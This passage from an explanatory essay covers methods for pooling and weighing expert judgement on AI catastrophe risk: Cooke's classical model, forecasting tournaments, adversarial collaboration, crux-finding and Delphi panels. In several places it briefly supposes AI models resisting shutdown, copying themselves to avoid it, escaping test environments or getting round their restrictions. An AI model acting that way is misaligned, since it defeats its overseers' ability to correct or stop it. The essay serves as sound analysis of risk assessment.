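For a perfectly calibrated expert, 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches get by luck alone. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. One of the ten answers falls below Ana's low value, four fall in each of her middle bands, and one falls above her high value. Her D is 0.044 and her 2ND is 0.89, which gives her a score of 0.83. Carla's ranges should have missed about one answer in ten, but they missed six, and her score is 0.0018.

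Calibration alone would reward an expert for giving ranges so wide that they say nothing. The information score therefore measures how far an expert concentrates probability compared with spreading it evenly over the whole range of possible answers:

information = p₁ ln(p₁/w₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/w₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/w₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/w₄)

Here *w* is the share of the range that each band covers, and the analyst averages the result over the questions. In the example, the range runs from 0 to 100. In real studies, it usually runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave or that proved true, extended by a tenth at each end.

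| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values | 25, 50, 75 | 30, 50, 70 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.305 | 0.173 | 0.003 |
| Weight, with a cut-off at 0.01 | 64% | 36% | 0 |

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Calibration matters far more, because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information rarely differs by more than a factor of three in real panels. Carla's narrow ranges give her by far the highest information score, but this hardly increases her weight.

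Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The cut-off encourages honesty, because experts who want as much weight as possible then do best in the long run by stating what they really believe. The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine where it should be. One way to set it is to score the pooled forecast on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then drops the worst-calibrated expert, scores the pool again, repeats this down the list, and keeps the version that scores highest.

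The combined forecast is then a linear pool with these weights. Suppose Carla is the only concerned expert and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, while Ana and Ben put it at 0.12%. The organization adopts the safeguard if it weights the experts equally, which gives 6.7%, but not if it uses the classical model, which gives 0.12%. If Ana were the only concerned expert instead, the classical model would give 12.8% and the organization would adopt the safeguard.

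With only ten questions, a single answer can change an expert's weight. If the third answer had been 46 instead of 40, Carla's calibration score would have been 0.014, above the cut-off, and she would have received about 5% of the weight. Real panels have the same problem. Colson and Cooke note that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

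### Montserrat and the ice sheets

Volcanologists had reason to want such a method after 1976, when the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months because of a major eruption that never came, while scientists argued in public about what the volcano would do. When the Soufrière Hills volcano on nearby Montserrat became active in July 1995, scientists there adopted the classical model. This was the first use of a formal procedure for pooling expert judgement in a volcanic emergency. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) describes an early round that polled five scientists in Britain and ten observatory staff.

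More than seventy people eventually took the test. The organizers had written the seed questions hurriedly in the first weeks, on such things as the share of volcanic deaths caused by pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and ash) and the cost of one well-known evacuation. Without adjustment, the method gave the best scorer 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Aspinall shows that scoring the test as if it had a third as many questions shrinks this ratio to 27 to 1, which the people who commission such studies usually find easier to accept. In a British study of dam safety, the organizers and the study's owners capped the ratio at 100 to 1. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean the weights depend on negotiation as well as measurement.

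The panel's forecasts for the volcano could also be checked against a long series of outcomes, which is rare. In *Risk assessment case history*, Aspinall and Wadge (2015) compared 110 of the panel's scenario probabilities with events, using the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a smaller squared error than a baseline. Of the 75 forecasts that bore on people's lives, 83% beat the baseline. This is good evidence that the panel knew something about the volcano, but weaker evidence for the weighting, because the baseline was an uninformed forecast rather than an equal-weight average of the same scientists' forecasts. Aspinall and Wadge, who both worked on the assessments, also say that few if any official decisions can be traced directly to specific advice from the panel.

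Sea-level rise is closer to the AI case, since nobody can check the forecasts for decades. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), 22 specialists at two workshops answered 16 seed questions and then estimated how much ice Greenland and Antarctica would lose. If the world warms by 5 °C by 2100, the panel's weighted estimate is that the ice sheets will add 51 cm to sea level, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

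The supplement by Bamber and colleagues lists scores for 20 of the specialists, with calibration ranging from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. The cut-off with the best score would have left only two people on the panel. Bamber and colleagues instead chose 0.01, which kept eight, so that both workshops would be represented. The two best scorers together still held 58% of the weight.

Among those eight, the weights made little difference to the forecast for 2100. Leaving aside a small baseline added later, the 95th percentile was 170 cm with performance weights and 179 cm with equal weights. For 2200 the gap was wider, with estimates of 735 cm and 844 cm. The test affected the forecast modestly once the panel had been chosen, and the larger decision was to give twelve specialists no weight.

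### Does the weighting beat a simple average?

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the questions used to set them, as they did in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed. A fair comparison needs new questions, but the quantities these panels were asked to estimate are mostly unobserved. Colson and Cooke therefore used each study's seed questions, whose answers were already known. They set the weights on 80% of these questions, scored the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split.

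Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. But the performance-weighted pool typically scored only 1.44 times as high as the equal-weight pool, compared with 3.36 times on the original questions. Across studies, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 7.5. It was 0.88 in an earlier study of ice sheets, meaning equal weighting scored higher there.

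The advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted pool was about twice as informative as the equal-weight pool, but its calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider that a small loss because individual experts' scores differ by factors of thousands. An engineer choosing a design value may well agree, but a regulator concerned mainly with extreme outcomes has less reason to, because a range that is too narrow understates their probability.

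Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none across 40.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who favours heads seems to have done better and gets four times the weight, so the pool gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens in reverse when the tester removes a head. Over ten tosses, this makes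 the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is.

That objection is sound, but the test Colson and Cooke prefer also involves a choice, since they proposed the 80% split in the same paper. When they average over splits of every size, performance weights win in 23 of 33 studies, a result with a 1.8% probability under pure chance. The advantage is probably real but fairly modest, and every version of the test measures it only on seed questions.

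### Forecasting tournaments

A separate tradition scores people's forecasts of yes-or-no events in the news, such as whether a government will fall by a given date. It ranks people by their average Brier score across all the questions, with the lowest score ranked first. The Brier score is proper, which means people get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they say it is certain.

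The score has weaknesses that matter for rare events. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.1% and 2% differ in score by 0.0004, about a sixtieth of the difference between forecasts of 60% and 62%. A forecaster could be wrong about small probabilities by a factor of twenty and barely drop in the rankings. Cooke also objects that anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who calls a coin fair gets the same score whether it comes up heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times.

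The American intelligence community sponsored the tournaments that produced the superforecasters. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers and won. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes the winning strategy. Each year the project put its top 2% of performers together in elite teams, which in Colson and Cooke's terms meant giving the other 98% of participants a weight of zero. If the top performers' success had been luck, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but they stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions for two years running.

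AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, apparently measured as a reduction in Brier score. Some of this advantage may come from teamwork rather than from selecting good forecasters, since the project also had its best forecasters work together. Still, Atanasov (2023) summarizes later work suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more to its accuracy than the method used to combine their answers.

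### What an outsider can check

A legislator choosing between two experts usually has neither seed scores nor Brier scores for them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson can still have good grounds for trusting one expert over the other, and lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

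Laypeople get limited help from experts' arguments because they cannot check the technical premises, but they can see whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of expertise, though he warns that a fast, smooth reply may only show good coaching. In the AI dispute, the well-known advocates on both sides have replies to the standard objections, so this sign is probably more useful for telling careful experts from careless ones than for choosing between the two sides.

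Counting the experts on each side is useful only if they formed their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Once a layperson knows that one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's thousand followers would agree either way, so their agreement adds nothing. An expert who reaches the same conclusion from separate experiments, or who agrees after seriously trying to refute the first expert's reasons, adds a good deal of evidence. AI experts on each side often share teachers, colleagues and reading lists, so an organization that counts them should ask how each one formed their view.

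Credentials are a version of the same evidence, because an institution awards them to people who have mastered what it considers fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and analyse models, but no established body certifies people's ability to judge whether those models could end civilization.

Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An organization should ask AI experts about their employers, shares and grants. The answers will count against people on both sides, because a company researcher may lose money if the legislature imposes a safeguard, and a safety researcher's next grant may depend on funders believing in the danger. Such interests are a good reason to give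 less weight to particular witnesses, but not to dismiss a whole side.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain date in 2130, but on that date anyone there will be able to see who was right. Outsiders can likewise check many of AI experts' claims within a year or two, about what the next models will do, how fast companies will adopt them and which safety measures will fail. For AI risk, track records and the experts' interests are the easiest of the five sources for an organization to use. It is harder to establish whether being right about such claims makes an expert much more likely to be right about catastrophe.

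### Choosing seed questions for something that has never happened

Everything above depends on the scored questions calling on the same skill as the question the organization needs answered. Aspinall says a fundamental assumption of the model is that past performance on the seed questions is a guide to future performance, and asks for seed questions that closely resemble the real ones. This was plausible on Montserrat because other volcanoes had erupted, the questions concerned the next few months, and the same people met again to see how they had done.

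There is no comparable record for AI catastrophe. If twenty similar civilizations had already built advanced AI, their outcomes would nearly settle the dispute, because at a 20% risk the chance that all twenty survived would be only about 1%. We have only our own civilization, and its outcome is not yet known. An organization also cannot assume that superforecasters' skill at short-range questions about world events carries over to AI risk. This matters because their median in the 2022 tournament fell on the other side of the 2% threshold from the AI experts' median.

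The usual answer is to take the seed questions from the same field. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) makes this part of the method's definition. For AI, an organization could ask how often a new model will try to get round its restrictions in a planned test, how much computing power the largest training run will use next year, or how many serious incidents companies will report. Such questions would at least identify experts who, like Carla, are far too sure of themselves, and their overconfidence may well carry over to other kinds of question.

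Seed questions are less likely to test the judgement that divides the two sides. An expert can predict next year's test results very well and still be wrong about whether a system far more capable than its makers would let them switch it off. The sides also disagree about which field the dispute belongs to. Concerned experts might choose seed questions about how models behave under pressure, while sceptical experts might choose questions about how quickly new technologies spread and how past predictions of disaster turned out. Each set would probably favour the people who proposed it. An organization could fairly take half the questions from each side, but neither half would necessarily test the judgement in dispute.

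It can, however, say how far it trusts the test. Suppose it gives a probability *t* that skill on the seed questions carries over to the risk of catastrophe, and would weight everyone equally if it doesn't. Its estimate is then

t × performance-weighted pool + (1 − t) × equal-weight pool

In the example where Carla is the only concerned expert, the two pooled estimates are 0.12% and 6.7%. The organization should still adopt the safeguard unless it is more than about 72% sure that the experts' answers to ten questions about percentages show whom to believe about existential risk.

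## Having opponents study their disagreement together

Neither averaging nor performance weighting shows why the experts' estimates differ, and sometimes the reason would change the decision. Suppose the sceptical side reached 0.12% by assuming, without saying so, that AI companies will adopt strong safeguards whatever the legislature does, while the concerned side reached 20% by assuming they won't. When someone points this out, the sceptics say that without those safeguards they would put the risk at 3%. Both estimates are now above the 2% threshold, so both sides want the safeguard. An organization that relied on the logarithmic pool of the original estimates, 1.70%, would have refused it.

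An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which opponents agree in advance on tests or questions whose results should change their views. It can expose misunderstandings like this one and produce better evidence about the remaining dispute. Each side has the knowledge and the motive to find flaws in a test that favours the other, so a test that both accept is hard for either to dismiss later. Even if nobody changes their mind, the organization learns what the experts actually disagree about.

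### The protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered this method. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, he was frustrated by debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman set out a protocol in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (2001). Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about a well-known error, in which people think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if the question asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. Mellers arbitrated.

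Under the protocol, the opponents first agree on the question and design a study to test it. Before seeing any data, each says which results would change their mind, at least partly, and how they would interpret results that went against them. The arbiter records these statements, because people tend to misremember what they predicted. The arbiter also settles disputes over the design and controls the data. The opponents accept beforehand that the first study will probably be inconclusive, so each side may propose a follow-up. They publish together whatever the outcome, with separate discussions of agreed length if they still disagree.

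The advance commitment matters most for a worldview disagreement. In terms of Bayes' rule, both sides have to state their likelihood ratios before the finding arrives. The sceptical forecaster who gave all five findings a ratio of 1 would have to name a result that would deserve a higher one, or admit that no feasible result would. Either answer would help an organization decide whether to pay for more research.

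### Income and consciousness

Kahneman later used the method to settle much of a dispute of his own. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who used a smartphone app to ask people how they felt, found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth worked together, with Mellers as facilitator, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023.

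They suspected that the earlier survey's questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness, because most people gave the top answers. If so, the plateau was real but applied only to unhappy people, and it should also appear among the least happy people in Killingsworth's data, which it did. *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* (Rohrer and Wenz, 2024) summarizes their finding that happiness rose with income up to $100,000 for people at every level of happiness, but above that no longer rose significantly among the less happy.

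The collaboration settled what the pattern in the data was, but not whether a pay rise would make an unhappy person happier. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers wrote that the suffering of the unhappy group diminishes as income increases, which sounds like a claim that earning more makes unhappy people suffer less. Rohrer and Wenz point out that this claim would require evidence that income causes the difference. It would also require people to keep roughly the same place in the happiness ranking whatever they earned.

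A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness and ruled out neither. The Cogitate Consortium reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system integrates information, and arises mainly towards the back of the cortex.

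Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this sustained synchronization. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity both when the image appeared and when it disappeared, but the second burst was mostly missing. Some of each theory's other predictions were confirmed. Neither camp gave up its theory. After the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

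The two projects differed in how directly they tested the disputed claim. Kahneman and Killingsworth disagreed about a pattern in survey answers and could look for it in data they both trusted. They also found an explanation on which both earlier results were correct, so neither had to accept that he had simply been wrong. In the consciousness study, a long chain of assumptions connected each theory to its predictions, so a defender of workspace theory could keep the theory and drop the assumption that people become conscious of an image's disappearance in the same way as its appearance. The camps also disagree about what a theory of consciousness should explain.

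The dispute over AI risk is more like the one about consciousness. Researchers can test whether today's models resist being switched off, but each side needs several further assumptions to get from the result to the chance of catastrophe by 2100, and it can revise those assumptions.

### Agreeing on the test but not on the verdict

Opponents can agree on a test and its result and still disagree about whose view the result supports. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (2025), Bowes, Clark and colleagues brought together psychologists who had published support for three rival views: that conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, that the two are about equally rigid, and that people at both extremes are the most rigid.

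The psychologists began with a list of 44 ways earlier researchers had measured rigidity. Each rated every measure independently, and the only one that satisfied them all was how far people revise a belief after reading evidence about it. They then tested political statements and information sources on 2,012 people, and kept statements that were balanced between left and right and sources that both sides trusted about equally. A moderator who had not helped design the studies analysed the data.

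Across two studies with 6,181 participants, Bowes and colleagues found that political ideology and extremism had very small effects on how much people revised their beliefs in response to evidence. In the second study, liberals moved an average of 14.7 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 12.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the combined data, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative revised their beliefs by about 0.6 to 1.0 points less. The corresponding difference for political extremism was 1.0 to 1.5 points.

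The psychologists agreed on these numbers but not on what they meant. Someone who thinks conservatives are more rigid can point out that the difference ran in the expected direction in both studies, while someone who thinks the two groups are alike can say that it is close to zero. The team had decided not to set a minimum effect in advance, because any cut-off would be arbitrary, so the design could not settle which reading was right.

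An organization that sponsors a collaboration on AI risk can avoid part of this problem, because its decision already sets a cut-off. For the safeguard, a result matters if it moves someone's estimate across 2%. The other difficulty is harder to avoid, because a test that both sides of the AI dispute accept may be narrow. The psychologists rejected 43 of the 44 measures, so their conclusions apply only to the one they kept.

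AI may make such projects easier to organize. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (June 2026), describes one such case. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether this error grows when the same group is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments. The error did grow, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

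Mellers and colleagues did not compare the project with one that had no AI assistance, so the AI may not have caused the convergence. They also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer. That claim would be harder to defend in a dispute about AI risk, because the company that built the tool has a stake in the answer.

### Measuring a crux

When experts can't run a decisive experiment, they can look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a party's view on the main dispute. Many plausible questions turn out not to be cruxes. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic called Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She gives a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI will be behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people. If both happened,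 her estimate would still be 3%, so this question is not a crux for her.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two measures the institute used to rank such questions. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

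Value of information measures how far the answer should move one person, on average. In the institute's example, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. The forecaster also gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise the risk to 28% if it did. The estimate for the other case follows, because the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%:

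(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%

If *p* is the forecaster's old probability and *q* the new one, the information gained from an answer is

gain = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much the forecaster expects to improve their logarithmic score by moving from *p* to *q*, if *q* is right. With logarithms to base 10, the gain is 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no, so

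value of information = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the value of the best possible question, whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, that question is worth 0.217, so the shutdown question is worth about 2% of the maximum.

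This second step is especially important when comparing the two sides. The institute chose a logarithmic measure because it thinks a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But under the formula above, the change from 15% to 18% still scores almost nine times as high. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% ranks higher only after each score is divided by its own maximum, which gives about 5% for that change and 0.8% for the change from 15% to 18%.

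Value of discrimination measures how far an answer should close the gap between two people. The measure of their disagreement adds what each would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's estimate, if the other were right. For two probabilities *a* and *b*, this simplifies to

disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

In the institute's example, Alice expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas) and Bob doesn't. Alice would put the risk of catastrophe at 60% whether or not AGI arrives, while Bob's estimate depends almost entirely on whether it does.

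| | Alice's risk of catastrophe | Bob's risk of catastrophe | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
| If AGI arrives | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| If AGI does not arrive | 60% | 0.4% | 1.53 |

Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. The method takes the geometric average of their odds, which is equivalent to a 50% chance, so their expected disagreement after the answer is half of 1.53, or about 0.77. Their disagreement before the answer is 1.28, and the value of discrimination is the expected reduction, about 0.52. A positive value means the answer should bring them closer together, and a negative value means further apart.

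Neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50%, though. By Alice's probabilities, the disagreement should shrink to about 0.02, while by Bob's it should grow to about 1.52, because he is nearly sure that AGI won't arrive and that his estimate will drop further. An organization that funded research into this question because of its high score would be relying on the compromise probability.

Neither measure takes the decision into account. The forecaster at 20% would buy the safeguard whether the answer to the shutdown question moved their estimate to 28% or to 15.7%, so the answer is worth nothing for that choice. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% sees a 2% chance of an alarming test result that would raise their estimate to 5%. The test's value of information is only about 0.0015, a third of the shutdown question's. But at 5% the safeguard would save 1.5 units on average, so if the sceptic could wait for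 the result before buying, the test would be worth 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03 units to them.

Sceptics can't expect many such results. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone with an estimate of 0.1% would be inconsistent if they gave more than a 10% chance of it later rising above 1%. By the same reasoning, someone at 0.12% can give at most a 6% chance of ever reaching the 2% threshold. Sceptics therefore expect any test that could change their decision to come out reassuringly, and they may agree to the test for that reason.

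The answers also need careful interpretation, because participants mostly said what they would believe if an event happened, which may differ from what the event would cause. A forecaster who heard that Congress had passed strict AI rules might raise their estimate of the risk, because frightening incidents had probably prompted the rules, and still think that the rules reduce it. The two sides may also imagine different events in response to the same question. If it asks whether an AI will resist shutdown, a concerned expert may picture a system that defies a government, while a sceptical expert may picture one that only technically counts. In the institute's own project, weeks of this work hardly changed the two sides' estimates.

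### Polling hundreds of experts in rounds

Adversarial collaborations take a lot of time from a few people. The Delphi method involves many more people and keeps them anonymous. Experts answer a questionnaire with reasons, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own, usually more than once. Because nobody knows who said what, junior members can disagree with famous ones. Experts who misread a question can also notice and correct the mistake.

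Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the method to ask 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the second and third rounds, the experts saw other participants' comments and charts of the earlier answers. They judged how severe each risk could be by 2030, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. Experts answered only about risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them judged each one.

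For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They also required a majority to choose the median itself, defined as more than 60% in the main text and more than 50% in the supplement. The experts largely agreed that users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, and that general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies were the most responsible.

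Agreement was much weaker in the middle of the scale. When the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the consensus rule, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference, because 5 was the highest possible answer, even for anyone who wanted to give a higher one.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, which in this study could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to things like democracy. The first finding listed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years. These figures are averages, in effect linear pools with equal weights, and the consensus rule did not apply to them.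 For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5% if organizations and governments carried on as usual and about 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

It is also unclear how much of the agreement came from the exchange of reasons. The paper gives the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds. Only 214 experts completed all three rounds, and if those who left disagreed more than those who stayed, the panel would look more united than it was. The later questionnaires were also pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. People who do move towards the group may simply be deferring to it. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project doubled a forecast because most of the others were higher.

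Saeri and colleagues consider the remaining disagreement over vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They consider the remaining disagreement over responsibility largely normative. For example, whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm caused by interactions among many AI systems depends on how much blame a distant contributor deserves and where in the supply chain the law should place liability.

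This is a plausible reading, but the ratings can't confirm it. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to and who contributes to the harm, and asked for a single score. An expert who gave a cloud company 2 out of 5 may have thought the company had no duty to act, or only that it lacked the means. Separate questions about each would have shown how much of the dispute was about facts.

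If the disagreement is mainly about values, a regulator could use further Delphi rounds to learn how many experts favour making cloud companies liable. But expertise in AI gives them no special authority on who should pay, so that choice belongs to the legislature. For the factual disputes, Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might succeed where Delphi did not, since Delphi panellists never have to say what evidence would change their minds.

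## Having opponents argue before someone who must decide

An adversarial collaboration needs opponents who will agree on a test, and some never will. In a debate, they don't have to agree on a test or concede anything. Each side argues for its own view and attacks the other's in front of a decider, such as a regulator or a legislative committee. The debate succeeds if the decider makes a better choice afterwards, even if both sides leave more convinced of their own views.

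In a debate, the decision-maker hears each view from people who believe it, and then from its most capable critics. Suppose a concerned expert tells a legislature that the danger is real because AI agents have escaped their test environments. A sceptical expert can ask how many escapes we should expect if AI posed no great danger. The concerned expert can ask in return what kind of incident would change the sceptic's mind. A briefing from one side would probably leave out one of these questions, and an average of the two sides' estimates leaves out both. Debate also suits a deadline, because when the vote is due, the decision-maker can stop listening and choose.

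### A court for scientific facts

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for scientific judgement in 1967, and a presidential task force he headed developed it into the science court in 1976. The court would rule on the facts in a controversy and leave the value judgements to elected officials.

Advocates from each side of the dispute would submit statements of fact. Any statement that the other side accepted would stand. The advocates would then cross-examine each other about the rest, and the judges would publish their findings. A summary of the task force's *Science Court Experiment* specifies judges with scientific training but no involvement in the field, and rules out policy recommendations.

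In *The Separation of Facts and Values*, Kantrowitz defended this division by arguing that science flourished once scientists could state facts that made the arbiters of values uncomfortable, such as the fact that the earth is not the centre of the universe. In the safeguard example, a science court could examine the evidence that the safeguard halves the risk. The legislature would still decide whether a catastrophe is a hundred times as bad as the safeguard's cost.

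Nobody has run a full science court on a live policy dispute. Minnesota came close in 1977, when the governor offered one to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line. The line's effects on health were a factual question, but the farmers also disputed whether the state needed the line and whether they should bear its burden. The parties never agreed on terms. A side that cares mostly about values, or expects to lose on the facts, has little reason to take part.

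The facts are also hard to separate from value judgments. Whether a chemical counts as hazardous depends on how much evidence of harm the judge requires, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The same is true of whether a model is safe to release. A court could establish how often a model evaded a shutdown command in a particular test, but it could not establish the probability of catastrophe by 2100 in the same way. The two sides disagree about what such tests imply, and the judges would have to choose a standard of evidence before ruling.

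### Team B

In 1976 American intelligence officials tried a contest without a neutral judge. They gave outsiders the same secret data that the official analysts used, to see whether it would support different conclusions about Soviet nuclear forces.

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members thought the official National Intelligence Estimates had been too optimistic. William Colby, the head of the CIA, put them off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes three outside panels, on Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and strategic objectives. The panel on objectives became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists William Van Cleave, General John Vogt and Seymour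 Weiss among those present. The organizers deliberately chose people who were more pessimistic about Soviet intentions than the official estimates were.

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted strategic superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It argued that the official analysts had missed this because they assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the panel with exposing this assumption and criticizing analysts who looked at each weapons programme in isolation.

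That criticism had some basis, since estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly predicted that the Soviet missile build-up would stop sooner than it did. Team B's claims were less accurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had fewer than half that many. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed a system for doing so anyway. If failing to find a system is as alarming as finding one, no finding can be reassuring. A CIA review in 1989 concluded that even the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast Soviet strategic forces were modernizing.

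In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, but said that the choice of members had "predetermined" the panel's conclusion. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He wrote that the purpose was to find out why the estimates had gone wrong, so it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with them.

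Moynihan is right that a panel chosen for its views can show how strong the case for those views is. But its conclusion is not evidence that the views are correct, because the panel would probably have reached the same conclusion even if they were wrong. This distinction disappeared once details leaked to the press. One article reported that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", which the committee called incorrect.

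The contest was also uneven. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents, and no panel argued that the official estimates were too alarming. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, wanted separate teams to each make the best case the evidence allowed. A regulator could follow that advice by asking a concerned team and a sceptical team to both attack a laboratory's safety assessment, with equally senior members and equal access to the data.

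The committee thought the technical panels had worked much better, with give-and-take between the outsiders and the official analysts. But a constructive exchange can still end in a shared mistake. In the mid-1980s, the CIA decided that it had been overestimating the accuracy of an important Soviet missile.

### Earthquakes and the fifth expert

Nuclear regulators in the United States need to know how likely an earthquake is to damage a power plant. Strong earthquakes are rare in the east of the country, so seismologists have little data there and disagree about how violently the ground would shake. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked five experts for models of this shaking and averaged the results. One expert, usually called expert 5, expected much stronger shaking than the others, and that expert's model dominated the average at many sites. A parallel study for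 the electricity industry produced much lower averages.

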